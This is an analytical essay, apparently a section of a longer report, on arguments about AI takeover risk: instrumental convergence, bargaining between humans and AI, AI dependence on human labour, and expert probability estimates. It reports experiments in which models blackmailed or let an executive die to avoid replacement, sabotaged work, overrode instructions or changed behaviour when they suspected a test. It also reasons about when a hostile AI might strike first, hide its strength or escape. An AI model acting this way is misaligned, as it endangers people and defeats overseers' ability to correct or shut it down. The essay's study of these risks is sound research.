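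Russell's system does harm because its instructions leave out something people care about. The more general idea of instrumental convergence holds that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Whether an AI wants to cure cancer or sell shoes, it will do better with more money and computers, and it will achieve nothing once somebody has switched it off. People control the money, the computers and the off switch, so almost any goal gives an AI some reason to take power away from them.

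In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects that this argument infers too quickly what an agent would do from what would be useful to it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument works only if an AI cares so little about people that it would permanently disempower all of them to get what it wants.

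Thorstad thinks systems trained on human writing are unlikely to be so single-minded. He gave GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, Russell's goal of curing cancer and asked whether it would give everyone tumours. It refused and explained why that would be wrong. This is a good reply to Russell's example, because the model clearly understood what a person asking for a cure would want. But an AI can understand human morality without being guided by it, and one planning to seize power would give the same answer.

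Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is some truth in instrumental convergence but that it may predict little. Without knowing an agent's goals, we often can't tell which of its options gives it more power. A billion dollars and a Senate seat, for example, give different kinds of power. The prediction is stronger for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, because control of everything would help with almost any goal. The idea is therefore a poor guide to how today's chatbots will behave, but a better guide to how a superintelligence would.

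### Is taking over worth the trouble?

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that taking over the world would take enormous effort and resources. Ruling the universe might help Grace a little in finding good romance, but it would be an absurd way to look for it. Similarly, an AI told to increase Amazon's market share might sell people far more than they need without murder ever being its best strategy.

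An AI might find a takeover much easier than a human would. Grace accepts this but asks whether it would be so much easier that an absurd plan becomes the obvious one. The answer depends on how much the AI could get without fighting. Suppose working with people would get it 90% of what it wanted, a successful takeover would get it everything, and a failed one would get it nothing. Then it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90%. But if working with people would get it only 1%, even a 2% chance would be worth taking. An AI that wants to run a good shop resembles the first case, while the paperclip machine, which wants all the matter there is, resembles the second.

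An AI also has less reason to seek power if its goal is short-term. Somebody who only wants to win a timed chess game has no reason to spend years getting rich first. People rarely plan a century ahead, so Grace sees limited commercial demand for AI systems that do. This argument is weaker for a system that works very fast, because it might be able to gain a lot of power within the time its goal allows.

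Grace also doubts that AI systems will pursue their goals so relentlessly. An ordinary thermostat turns the heating on and off, whereas a relentless one might buy research, influence the culture and build a mining empire to keep a room at the right temperature. Most customers would want something much closer to the ordinary one, because a relentless system would cause its owner trouble long before it threatened humanity. In one future described in Grace's essay, written a few months before the release of ChatGPT, companies mostly want systems that turn inputs into outputs without trying to change the world. Companies now sell agents that pursue goals through long tasks, so that particular hope has weakened, although these agents are still far less relentless than the imagined thermostat.

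Grace's broadest objection is that the same argument would apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from society's, they can do things no individual could, and they seek power. They cause real problems, but people don't usually expect them to end the world. States also have power that they don't use this way. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't use them to conquer the rest of the world.

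The usual reply is that corporations and armies consist of people, who have families and may refuse terrible orders, while an AI might contain no such people. Grace anticipates this and says that the argument for AI risk then has to include these differences explicitly. That is fair, and stating the differences also shows which restraints would carry over, since an AI that lacked a conscience would still suffer losses in a war.

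Grace concludes that AI is a reasonable thing to worry about, but doesn't see how anyone could think disaster overwhelmingly likely.

### What models do when a goal is at stake

Researchers can test part of this by giving a model a goal and a harmful way to protect it. The best-known experiments date from 2025. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes tests of 16 models from several companies. Each model played an AI agent that had a goal, such as serving American interests, and read a fictional firm's email. The emails showed that the firm was abandoning that goal, that an executive was about to replace the agent, and that he was having an affair.

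In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. The table shows how often five of the models blackmailed him or left him to die, in 100 runs of each test.

| | Blackmail, with a conflicting goal and a threat of replacement | Blackmail, with only a threat of replacement | Left him to die, with a conflicting goal and a threat of replacement |
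|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 0% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. This fits instrumental convergence, because the models did harm when somebody blocked their goal or threatened their survival. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway, which counts against Thorstad's view that moral understanding makes such behaviour unlikely.

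But the researchers had made it hard for the models to behave well. They wrote the emails so that harm seemed to be the only way to succeed, and they kept revising the scenarios to make two Claude models misbehave. Anthropic called the deadly version "extremely contrived" and said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. The models may also have realised they were being tested. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested.

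In Anthropic's later study *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mostly attribute the misbehavior to a gap in the models' safety training, which consisted largely of ordinary chats and hardly covered agents that act on their own. Claude seems to have treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI character to behave. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

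If this is right, the blackmail came more from imitating fiction than from a calculated pursuit of power. That makes it weaker evidence for instrumental convergence, but not weaker evidence that AI is dangerous. The Next Web (2026) points out that the victim is harmed just as much if the AI is only playing a role.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to train the behaviour away. Training on examples in which an AI resisted a similar temptation only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, averaged over three tests. When the examples also showed good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%. A far smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas worked just as well. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, combined with stories about well-behaved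 AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the original test, according to The Next Web. Haiku 4.5's score means little, because it had trained on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 had also trained on such scenarios. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The later scores are better evidence that training can change how a model treats people who get in its way.

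Models still misbehave in other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested models from six developers in new simulations. Some models helped a user hide fraud, and some overrode their instructions because they objected to the work. One model secretly sabotaged an experiment in more than half of its runs, while most of the others followed instructions or intervened openly. The researchers were searching for failures, so these rates don't show how often models would do this in real use.

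None of these tests gave a model a realistic chance of ruling the world, the situation in which Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be most predictive. Kutasov and colleagues say that they don't know whether their methods will keep working on more capable models, and that their checks can't rule out a catastrophic action by Claude.

### Why fight when you could make a deal?

Even an AI with hostile goals might prefer to negotiate. Wars destroy things that both sides want, so rational enemies usually do better by dividing those things without a fight. Political scientists call this the bargaining model of war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies it to AI systems that are about as powerful as humanity and whose goals conflict with ours.

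Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over. Fighting is then worth 40% to each side on average, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 40%. Better odds for one side would change which splits are acceptable, but some always would be, because the range of acceptable splits is as wide as the share that war would destroy.

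Wars still happen, partly because the two sides disagree about who would win. If each thought it had a 70% chance, each might value fighting at 56% of what is at stake, and no split can give both sides 56%. Goldstein expects humans and AI to disagree in this way, because nobody can convert a benchmark score into a chance of victory and there is no earlier war between them to learn from. Leaders who think of AI as just a tool may also assume they can't lose.

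### A promise that nobody can rely on

Two sides that agree about the odds can still fail to make a deal if one of them is getting stronger quickly. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 because it feared what Iraq could do later. Goldstein thinks humans could come to see AI the same way.

Suppose the world produces 100 units of resources in each of two periods. A war in the first period would destroy 20 units in each period and give the rest to the winner. The AI has a 10% chance of winning a war in the first period and a 90% chance in the second. The table shows what each side would get over both periods, using averages where the result depends on a war.

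| | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack in the first period | 144 | 16 |
| Both sides keep to an 80–20 split | 160 | 40 |
| The AI gives up everything at first, then takes the least it would accept | 128 | 72 |

Both sides would do better with the 80–20 split than with a war. But in the second period the AI could expect 72 units from fighting, so it would no longer settle for 20. The humans can foresee this. Even if the AI let them have everything in the first period, they would get at most 28 units in the second, so they do better by attacking straight away.

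This is a commitment problem, and it depends on how fast the AI gains strength. If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 50%, the humans could get up to 60 units in the second period, or 160 in all, and would have no need to attack. Goldstein therefore worries most about sudden jumps in ability and AI systems that improve themselves. He recommends limiting how fast AI capabilities grow.

In this example the humans start the war, but their "attack" might only be switching the AI off or retraining it, which developers may do anyway. An AI that expected this could strike first or hide how strong it was becoming. An off switch is also hard to bargain over, because agreeing to one makes the AI weaker in every later negotiation. Humans would face the same problem if they promised to let the AI improve itself, because that would strengthen its position against them.

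AI might be better than people at making promises that others can trust. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a commitment as binding yourself so that breaking your word is impossible or would leave you worse off. For instance, an AI could commit to erasing private information someone had shown it. People would find it much harder to trust an AI's promise not to use future power, because they would need to know how it would behave once they could no longer stop it.

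### Where would the fighting stop?

A war between humans and AI could stop short of extermination. Schelling observed that enemies often limit a war by stopping at lines both can recognise, such as a river, a border or the use of nuclear weapons. Goldstein calls these lines focal points and thinks many of them would be missing in a war between humans and AI.

He illustrates the problem with a simple game. If both sides fight a limited war, each gets 0.4. If both fight a total war, each gets 0.1. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side does better by holding back only if its enemy does the same, so each needs a reason to expect restraint from the other.

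Human armies often hold back because both sides have something similar to lose. A country may spare enemy cities so that the enemy will spare its own. An AI might have no cities or civilians to lose, and a disease couldn't infect it. Its data centres might be in human cities, where people couldn't bomb them without killing their own side.

This contrast is somewhat overdrawn, because an AI could also lose places, such as data centres and power stations. Goldstein himself suggests publishing "price lists" that match each human city with a group of computers. He also proposes giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that the two sides would have a border to fight over rather than the whole world. But an AI with its own land and industry would need people less, which could remove a stronger reason for peace.

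Goldstein also says that the bargaining model does not apply to a superintelligence dramatically stronger than humanity, just as it does not apply to people who step on anthills.

### What people would have to offer

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, asks what would keep people well off alongside a far more capable AI that doesn't care about them. In Mohseni's model, people need leverage, meaning that either the AI depends on something they supply or they can do it serious damage.

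Suppose people need 30% of the world's resources to live as well as they did before AI. An AI that leaves them that much keeps 70%. If it could produce only half as much without people, taking everything would be worth 50% to it, so it would do better by sharing. If it could produce 80% as much without them, it would do better by taking everything.

The AI's raw ability makes no difference to this comparison. An AI that was a million times more productive would still do better by sharing if it lost half its output without people. AI could even reduce the share people need. If it made resources ten times as productive, people in the model would need only 10% of them to live as well as before. As long as that share was also enough to keep them working, the AI would do better by sharing until it could produce more than 90% as much without them.

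Once an AI no longer needed people at all, they would have to rely on its goodwill unless they could destroy a larger share of its output than the share they needed to live on. Mohseni assumes that AI becomes more independent of people as it becomes more capable, but this may not happen if new kinds of human work keep appearing.

Losing a favorable arrangement with an AI is also very different from being killed by it. Mohseni cites Matthew Barnett's counterargument that an AI which no longer needs people has less reason to harm them too. That may be true if people pose no threat and occupy nothing the AI wants, but they use a lot of land and energy and could build a rival AI.

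### How long will AI need people?

An AI that could sustain itself would no longer depend on people, but it would have to repair its own power stations, mine its own quartz and turn the quartz into chips. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an exchange in Asterisk magazine, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when this will happen. Cotra, a forecaster at METR, thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robotics, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

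Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world take longer than people expect. Six years before the exchange, he watched small robots deliver lunches on a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. They worked well but still aren't everywhere, perhaps because they need repairs and don't earn much. Self-driving taxis took years longer than many people predicted to go from handling 99% of situations to nearly all.

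Humanoid robots face harder problems. A human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it. A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, while a robot whose elbow motor fails every week is of little use. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs with cheaper specialised machines and keep hiring people for the rest.

Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, and AI is improving quickly. She expects general-purpose robots to learn many physical tasks at around the same time, as language models did with writing essays, coding and answering history questions. She also thinks a superintelligence might avoid the problem by inventing tiny machines, partly based on biology, that copy themselves.

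They disagree about factories too. Lee argues that if everyone who works in the chip industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and the textbooks, getting the factories running again might take decades, because much of what the workers know isn't written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn the rest by trial and error. The shortage of AI chips gives companies a strong reason to try, though Lee isn't sure that replacing the workers would make the factories much faster.

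The time needed to build a large robot workforce depends heavily on how fast production grows. Cotra believes manufacturers now make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they made 10,000 this year, making a total of 100 million, roughly the smallest number Lee has in mind, would take about 14 years if production doubled every year and about nine if it tripled. Both calculations assume the robots are good enough to be worth making and don't wear out.

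Both would watch the number of humanoid robots and how quickly they improve. Cotra would look especially at robot hands and at how far machines have taken over the work of making chips and generating electricity. If general-purpose robotics made no progress for a few years, she would move her forecast later. Lee cares most about cost and ease of repair. A rapid rise in the number of cheap, reliable robots would convince him that he was wrong, even if their hands were clumsy.

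### Attack now or wait?

Cotra guesses that AI systems currently need tens of millions of people to keep them running. An AI that killed those people would soon lose its electricity, and later its chips. Trying to wipe out humanity early would therefore be irrational for any AI that wants to keep existing or has goals that would take time to achieve. Tricking nuclear powers into war would be especially self-defeating, since the war would destroy power stations, chip factories and probably many of the data centres the AI was running on.

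Dependence gives less protection to any particular person. If an AI needed tens of millions of workers, that would be around 1% of humanity or less, so it could in principle spare them and attack others. This wouldn't be easy, because those workers depend on farmers, doctors and many suppliers. But the number of people an AI needs could shrink as automation spreads. Cotra worries about an AI that needs only thousands of people, because it might be able to find that many willing helpers or force that many people to help. Lee doubts that thousands would be enough, because mines, forests and telephone lines are spread all over the world, and each would need somebody nearby for the jobs that robots can't do.

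An AI could also wait, behaving well and making itself useful while people build the robots for profit. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 462*, treats progress towards self-sustaining AI as a measure of how much bargaining power people are losing. On this view, good behaviour by an AI that still needs people is weak evidence of how it would behave once it no longer needs them.

Waiting would also be risky for a hostile AI, because its developers might stop it. If they had a 5% chance of doing so each year, the AI would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only about an 8% chance of lasting 50. Waiting is therefore a much better strategy if Cotra is right than if Lee is. Companies replace their models every year or two, so a patient AI would have to pass its aims on to successors or escape from its developers. An AI that expected to be replaced soon might act early, but it would have more reason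 to copy itself or bargain than to kill the people who kept it running.

An AI might also misjudge its position and attack before it could survive without people. Or it might not care about surviving, if its only goal was for people to die. Either kind of AI could do enormous damage, but it couldn't hunt down the survivors once its power failed, as RAND's fourth requirement implies.

People face a similar choice about timing. While AI still needs them, they can demand better safeguards or refuse to build the factories that would make it independent. Each year of automation weakens their bargaining position, and the companies and countries that benefit from it have little reason to stop. Cotra would like somebody to map everything AI systems need and count how many people they still depend on, so that others could see the number falling.

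## How likely do experts think it is, and can the argument be tested?

People's estimates of the chance that AI leads to "doom" range from less than 0.01% to more than 99%. They often mean different things by doom, and hardly any of them are estimating the chance that AI would use weapons or turn people against one another.

### Estimates of what?

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he called the risk from existing models low. He was therefore thinking of future systems that improve themselves.

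In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, estimated how likely an AI takeover is. In a Toronto lecture quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defined takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and run the world as humans do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. If development continues as fast as possible, Christiano thinks the chance of this within three years is "something like a coin flip". He considers it "reasonably likely" that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require any deaths.

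A week later, speaking as a private citizen, he said on a podcast that the risk of takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year, according to the podcast's host (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). This second figure is an estimate of what AI could do, not of how likely a takeover is.

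Christiano's estimates also show how much the choice of outcome matters. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, the chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future in that time, by any means, at 46%. Of these, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes only the 46% in its list of experts' estimates, though it warns that people define doom differently.

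Geoffrey Hinton estimates the probability at 10% to 20%. He told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is making a wild guess, and Axios quotes him as adding, "They're just giving you their gut feeling." Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest prize with Hinton and Bengio, also thinks any number is a wild guess but considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

| Who | When | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
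|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | a decade | above 10% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | one year | nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover, with development as fast as possible | three years | about 50% |
| Hinton | reported September 2026 | "doom" | not stated | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | reported September 2026 | a catastrophic outcome | not stated | 10–25% |
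| LeCun | listed in 2025 | "doom" | not stated | below 0.01% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | not stated | median 5% |
| AI experts in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | human extinction caused by AI | by 2100 | median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | human extinction caused by AI | by 2100 | median 0.38% |

None of these estimates is specific to weapons or manipulation. In Toronto, Christiano described a form of manipulation but gave no probability for it. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports him saying that an AI working against human control could recruit human allies, play people with conflicting goals against each other, or create so much confusion that the public couldn't tell whether AI, a government or a technology company was to blame for a crisis.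 Someone who accepted Hubinger's 10% would still have to guess how much of it involves weapons or manipulation, and nobody has published a good basis for that guess.

### How much are the numbers worth?

The figure of 1,321 researchers comes from a 2023 survey, led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, of 2,778 people who work on AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean answer as 16.2%, which is more than three times the median of 5% because a minority gave very high numbers. It is therefore accurate to report either that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5% or that researchers on average put it at 16%.

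Other researchers in the survey answered different versions of the question. When the question specified the next 100 years, the mean was 14.4%. When it asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans being unable to control AI, the median was 10%. The 10% and the 5% can't both be right, because losing control is only one way for AI to cause such an outcome. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent, but the group's answer doubled when the question suggested a cause. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts acknowledges that apparently unimportant choices of framing affect the answers, and says it keeps asking every version for this reason.

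The estimates also depend heavily on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave a mean of 50.5% on a question adapted from the researchers' survey. People who are worried about AI are more likely to attend such an event. The same selection effect probably applies, less strongly, to people who choose a career in AI safety.

Organizers of forecasting tournaments try to do better by recruiting people with good records. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, 169 people took part in one that covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The AI experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares domain experts with superforecasters on 38 short-term questions settled by mid-2025. The two groups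 did about equally well, so we can't use their records to decide whom to believe about 2100. Even a clear difference would have proved little, because skill at predicting the next three years may not help much in predicting an event that has never happened.

The institute polled another panel in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that both experts and superforecasters think a major harmful event driven by AI is more likely than not by 2050, though such an event could fall far short of extinction.

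*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the same question that researchers had answered in the survey. The models' answers add little independent evidence, because they were trained on text in which people argue about these numbers.

These estimates show that many experts take the danger seriously and that others dismiss it. The estimates are much too unreliable to show whether the true probability is 1% or 20%.

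### Could anything count against the argument?

Toby Walsh complains that the argument puts its critics in a catch-22. Critics who ask how a superintelligence would kill everyone are told that no human could know. If they show that a particular method would leave survivors, as RAND's researchers tried to, they are told that a superintelligence would think of a better one. It is hard to see how critics could test the argument, other than by waiting, if no analysis of possible methods can count against its conclusion.

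In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), seven philosophers and other scholars defend the concern. They consider the argument that people would have several chances to step in, for example by refusing to automate the whole economy or to give an AI access to weapons. They reply that a superintelligence would by definition be far better than people at planning and persuasion, so it would probably get resources without our help, break into military networks and copy itself before anyone could switch it off.

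Defining a superintelligence as better than people at a task doesn't establish that it would succeed at that task. A system could forecast the weather far better than any meteorologist and still be unable to predict whether it will rain in Paris a year from today. Whether a superintelligence could get into a well-guarded military network depends on the network as well as on the intelligence. If we define superintelligence so that it always succeeds, the conclusion follows, but we then have to ask whether such a system could exist.

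Swoboda and colleagues make a more testable argument about the chance to stop before anyone builds a superintelligence. They doubt that people would recognise the danger in time or agree to stop, and point out that no leading lab joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. Evidence about how people behave can count for or against these claims.

The usual reply to the catch-22 is Yudkowsky and Soares's point that we can predict that Stockfish will win without predicting its moves. This is a good reply to the claim that a forecast is useless unless it includes the method. But the chess forecast is reliable for three reasons, none of which applies to the forecast about superintelligence.

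Stockfish has a record. It has beaten people so often that we would be foolish to expect anything else, whereas no superintelligence has ever opposed humanity. We also know what Stockfish is trying to do, because its programmers built it to win at chess. Nobody knows what a future AI would want, and some of the goals it might have would give it little reason to fight. Finally, everything that matters in chess is on the board. Wars and political crises involve hidden information and luck, so the more skilful side sometimes loses. (Luck matters less to a player who can try many times, so this would protect us less against an AI that could survive its failures.)

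The argument could be true even though it is hard to test. Walsh's dog could be killed in a thermonuclear war even though it can't assess the case for one. But if human reasoning about a superintelligence's methods is worthless, that applies to the frightening scenarios as well as to RAND's reassuring ones.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Other critics object to the attention the subject gets. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes their complaint that a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts society from the problems AI already causes, including discrimination and threats to privacy and workers' rights. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made a similar case, as did a 2024 blog post by David Thorstad.

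Swoboda and colleagues set this out as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation.
- It helps companies frame the public discussion around the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

The second premise is that these effects, if they are real, distract from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it was happening, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it drew attention away from present harms. They found little support at any step. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks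 from the largest models, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts.

They concede there may be some distraction. Someone worried about bias might want developers to clean up their training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this a waste of effort. Overall, they conclude that the distraction argument lacks empirical support.

One of the seven is employed by the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter asking for a pause, so the paper is not neutral. Its evidence suggests that present harms have kept getting attention, but critics claim they would have got more if people had talked less about extinction, and nobody has measured that. The laws the paper cites date from 2024 or earlier, long before the alarm of September 2026.

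A warning that AI could kill everyone may be true even if it distracts from other problems. With weapons and manipulation, the same work often addresses both present harms and the risk of extinction. If armed forces gave officers enough time to check the targets that software recommends, they would protect civilians in today's wars and make it harder for a hostile AI to misuse that software later. A company that stops its chatbot from encouraging a violent user helps that user's family now and learns something about preventing manipulation on a larger scale.

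### Where optimists and pessimists part

If people disagreed about AI risk because they had different values, more evidence would do little to resolve their disagreement. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of the disagreement in nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent people in AI. They used language models to break each guest's reasoning into premises, and compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. For each pair that conflicted, they identified the root disagreements, those that would remain if the others were resolved.

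| Subject | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The guests talked a lot about facts but disagreed about them less often than one would expect. About two-thirds of their root disagreements concerned what causes what or what will happen.

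LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with countermeasures keeping pace. Like Vitalik Buterin, he expects people's own AI assistants to block manipulative messages much as a spam filter does, and he thinks these assistants would be at least as smart as the attacker. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of doom above 99%, compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more, and that a failure would leave no second chance.

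Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a failure. Koçak and colleagues see a broader split among all the guests, between those who think of AI as something engineers design and can therefore anticipate, and those who think its abilities emerge in ways its makers don't foresee.

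The guests on one podcast are not a fair sample of experts, and the analysis depends on how language models sorted the arguments. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but that doesn't confirm that the models later classified the disagreements correctly. But a very different project had a similar result. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it in 2023. Koçak and colleagues report that this group, too, was divided more by forecasts and ideas about causes than by morals, and that its members' views barely moved closer together.

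That last result is discouraging, because evidence is supposed to settle disagreements about causes and forecasts. But the participants had mostly arguments rather than evidence to exchange, and experiments could now test some of their disagreements.

### What can be tested now

LeCun's spam filter would be a good first thing to test. Researchers could repeat the contest in which AI systems out-argued champion debaters, but give half the participants an assistant that reads the conversation and points out false or manipulative claims. If the persuader's effect almost disappeared, LeCun and Buterin would have good evidence for their main defence. If the effect hardly changed, they would need a different defence. Using the same model as persuader and assistant would also show whether the assistant was less likely to expose a copy of itself.

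Researchers could also test more realistically whether an AI could manipulate leaders. They could put serving officers or diplomats through a simulated crisis, with colleagues to consult and several sources of information, and give some of the teams an AI adviser with secret instructions to push for escalation. We would learn more about war from comparing the teams' decisions than from measuring opinions on British housing policy. The exercise would not show how people behave when real lives are at stake, but armed forces already rely on exercises with the same limitation.

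The risks of delegation are easier to study because the systems already exist. Armed forces can record how long officers spend on each recommendation, how often they reject one, and whether they catch errors planted in exercises. Human experts could also answer the crisis scenarios that Jensen's team gave to AI models. The main obstacle is secrecy, since a government that found its officers approving everything would be unlikely to publish the result.

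An AI's motives are harder to test. Developers can give a model a reason to harm people and see what it does, as Anthropic did in its blackmail experiments. But Christiano warns, according to Gibbs, that AI systems can become aware of a test and are already adjusting their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. Blackmail in a test therefore shows that a model can behave this way, but good behaviour doesn't show that a model is safe, because it may have noticed the test. As models improve, good behaviour will matter more, but tests will probably become less reliable evidence of it.

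Waiting to see whether disaster happens is a poor test, even leaving aside the harm if it does, because it separates high risks from low ones slowly. Suppose you think the yearly risk of takeover is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. After one year without a takeover, you should still give the 10% figure a 48% chance of being right, and after ten years, 28%.

Forecasts about what AI can do can be checked sooner. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence will exist by November 2027 if developers don't slow down, so its arrival by then would be unlikely but not astonishing. Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee have already said which developments in robotics would change their minds about self-sufficiency. Other pessimists and optimists could say in advance what would change their minds about persuasion and military delegation.
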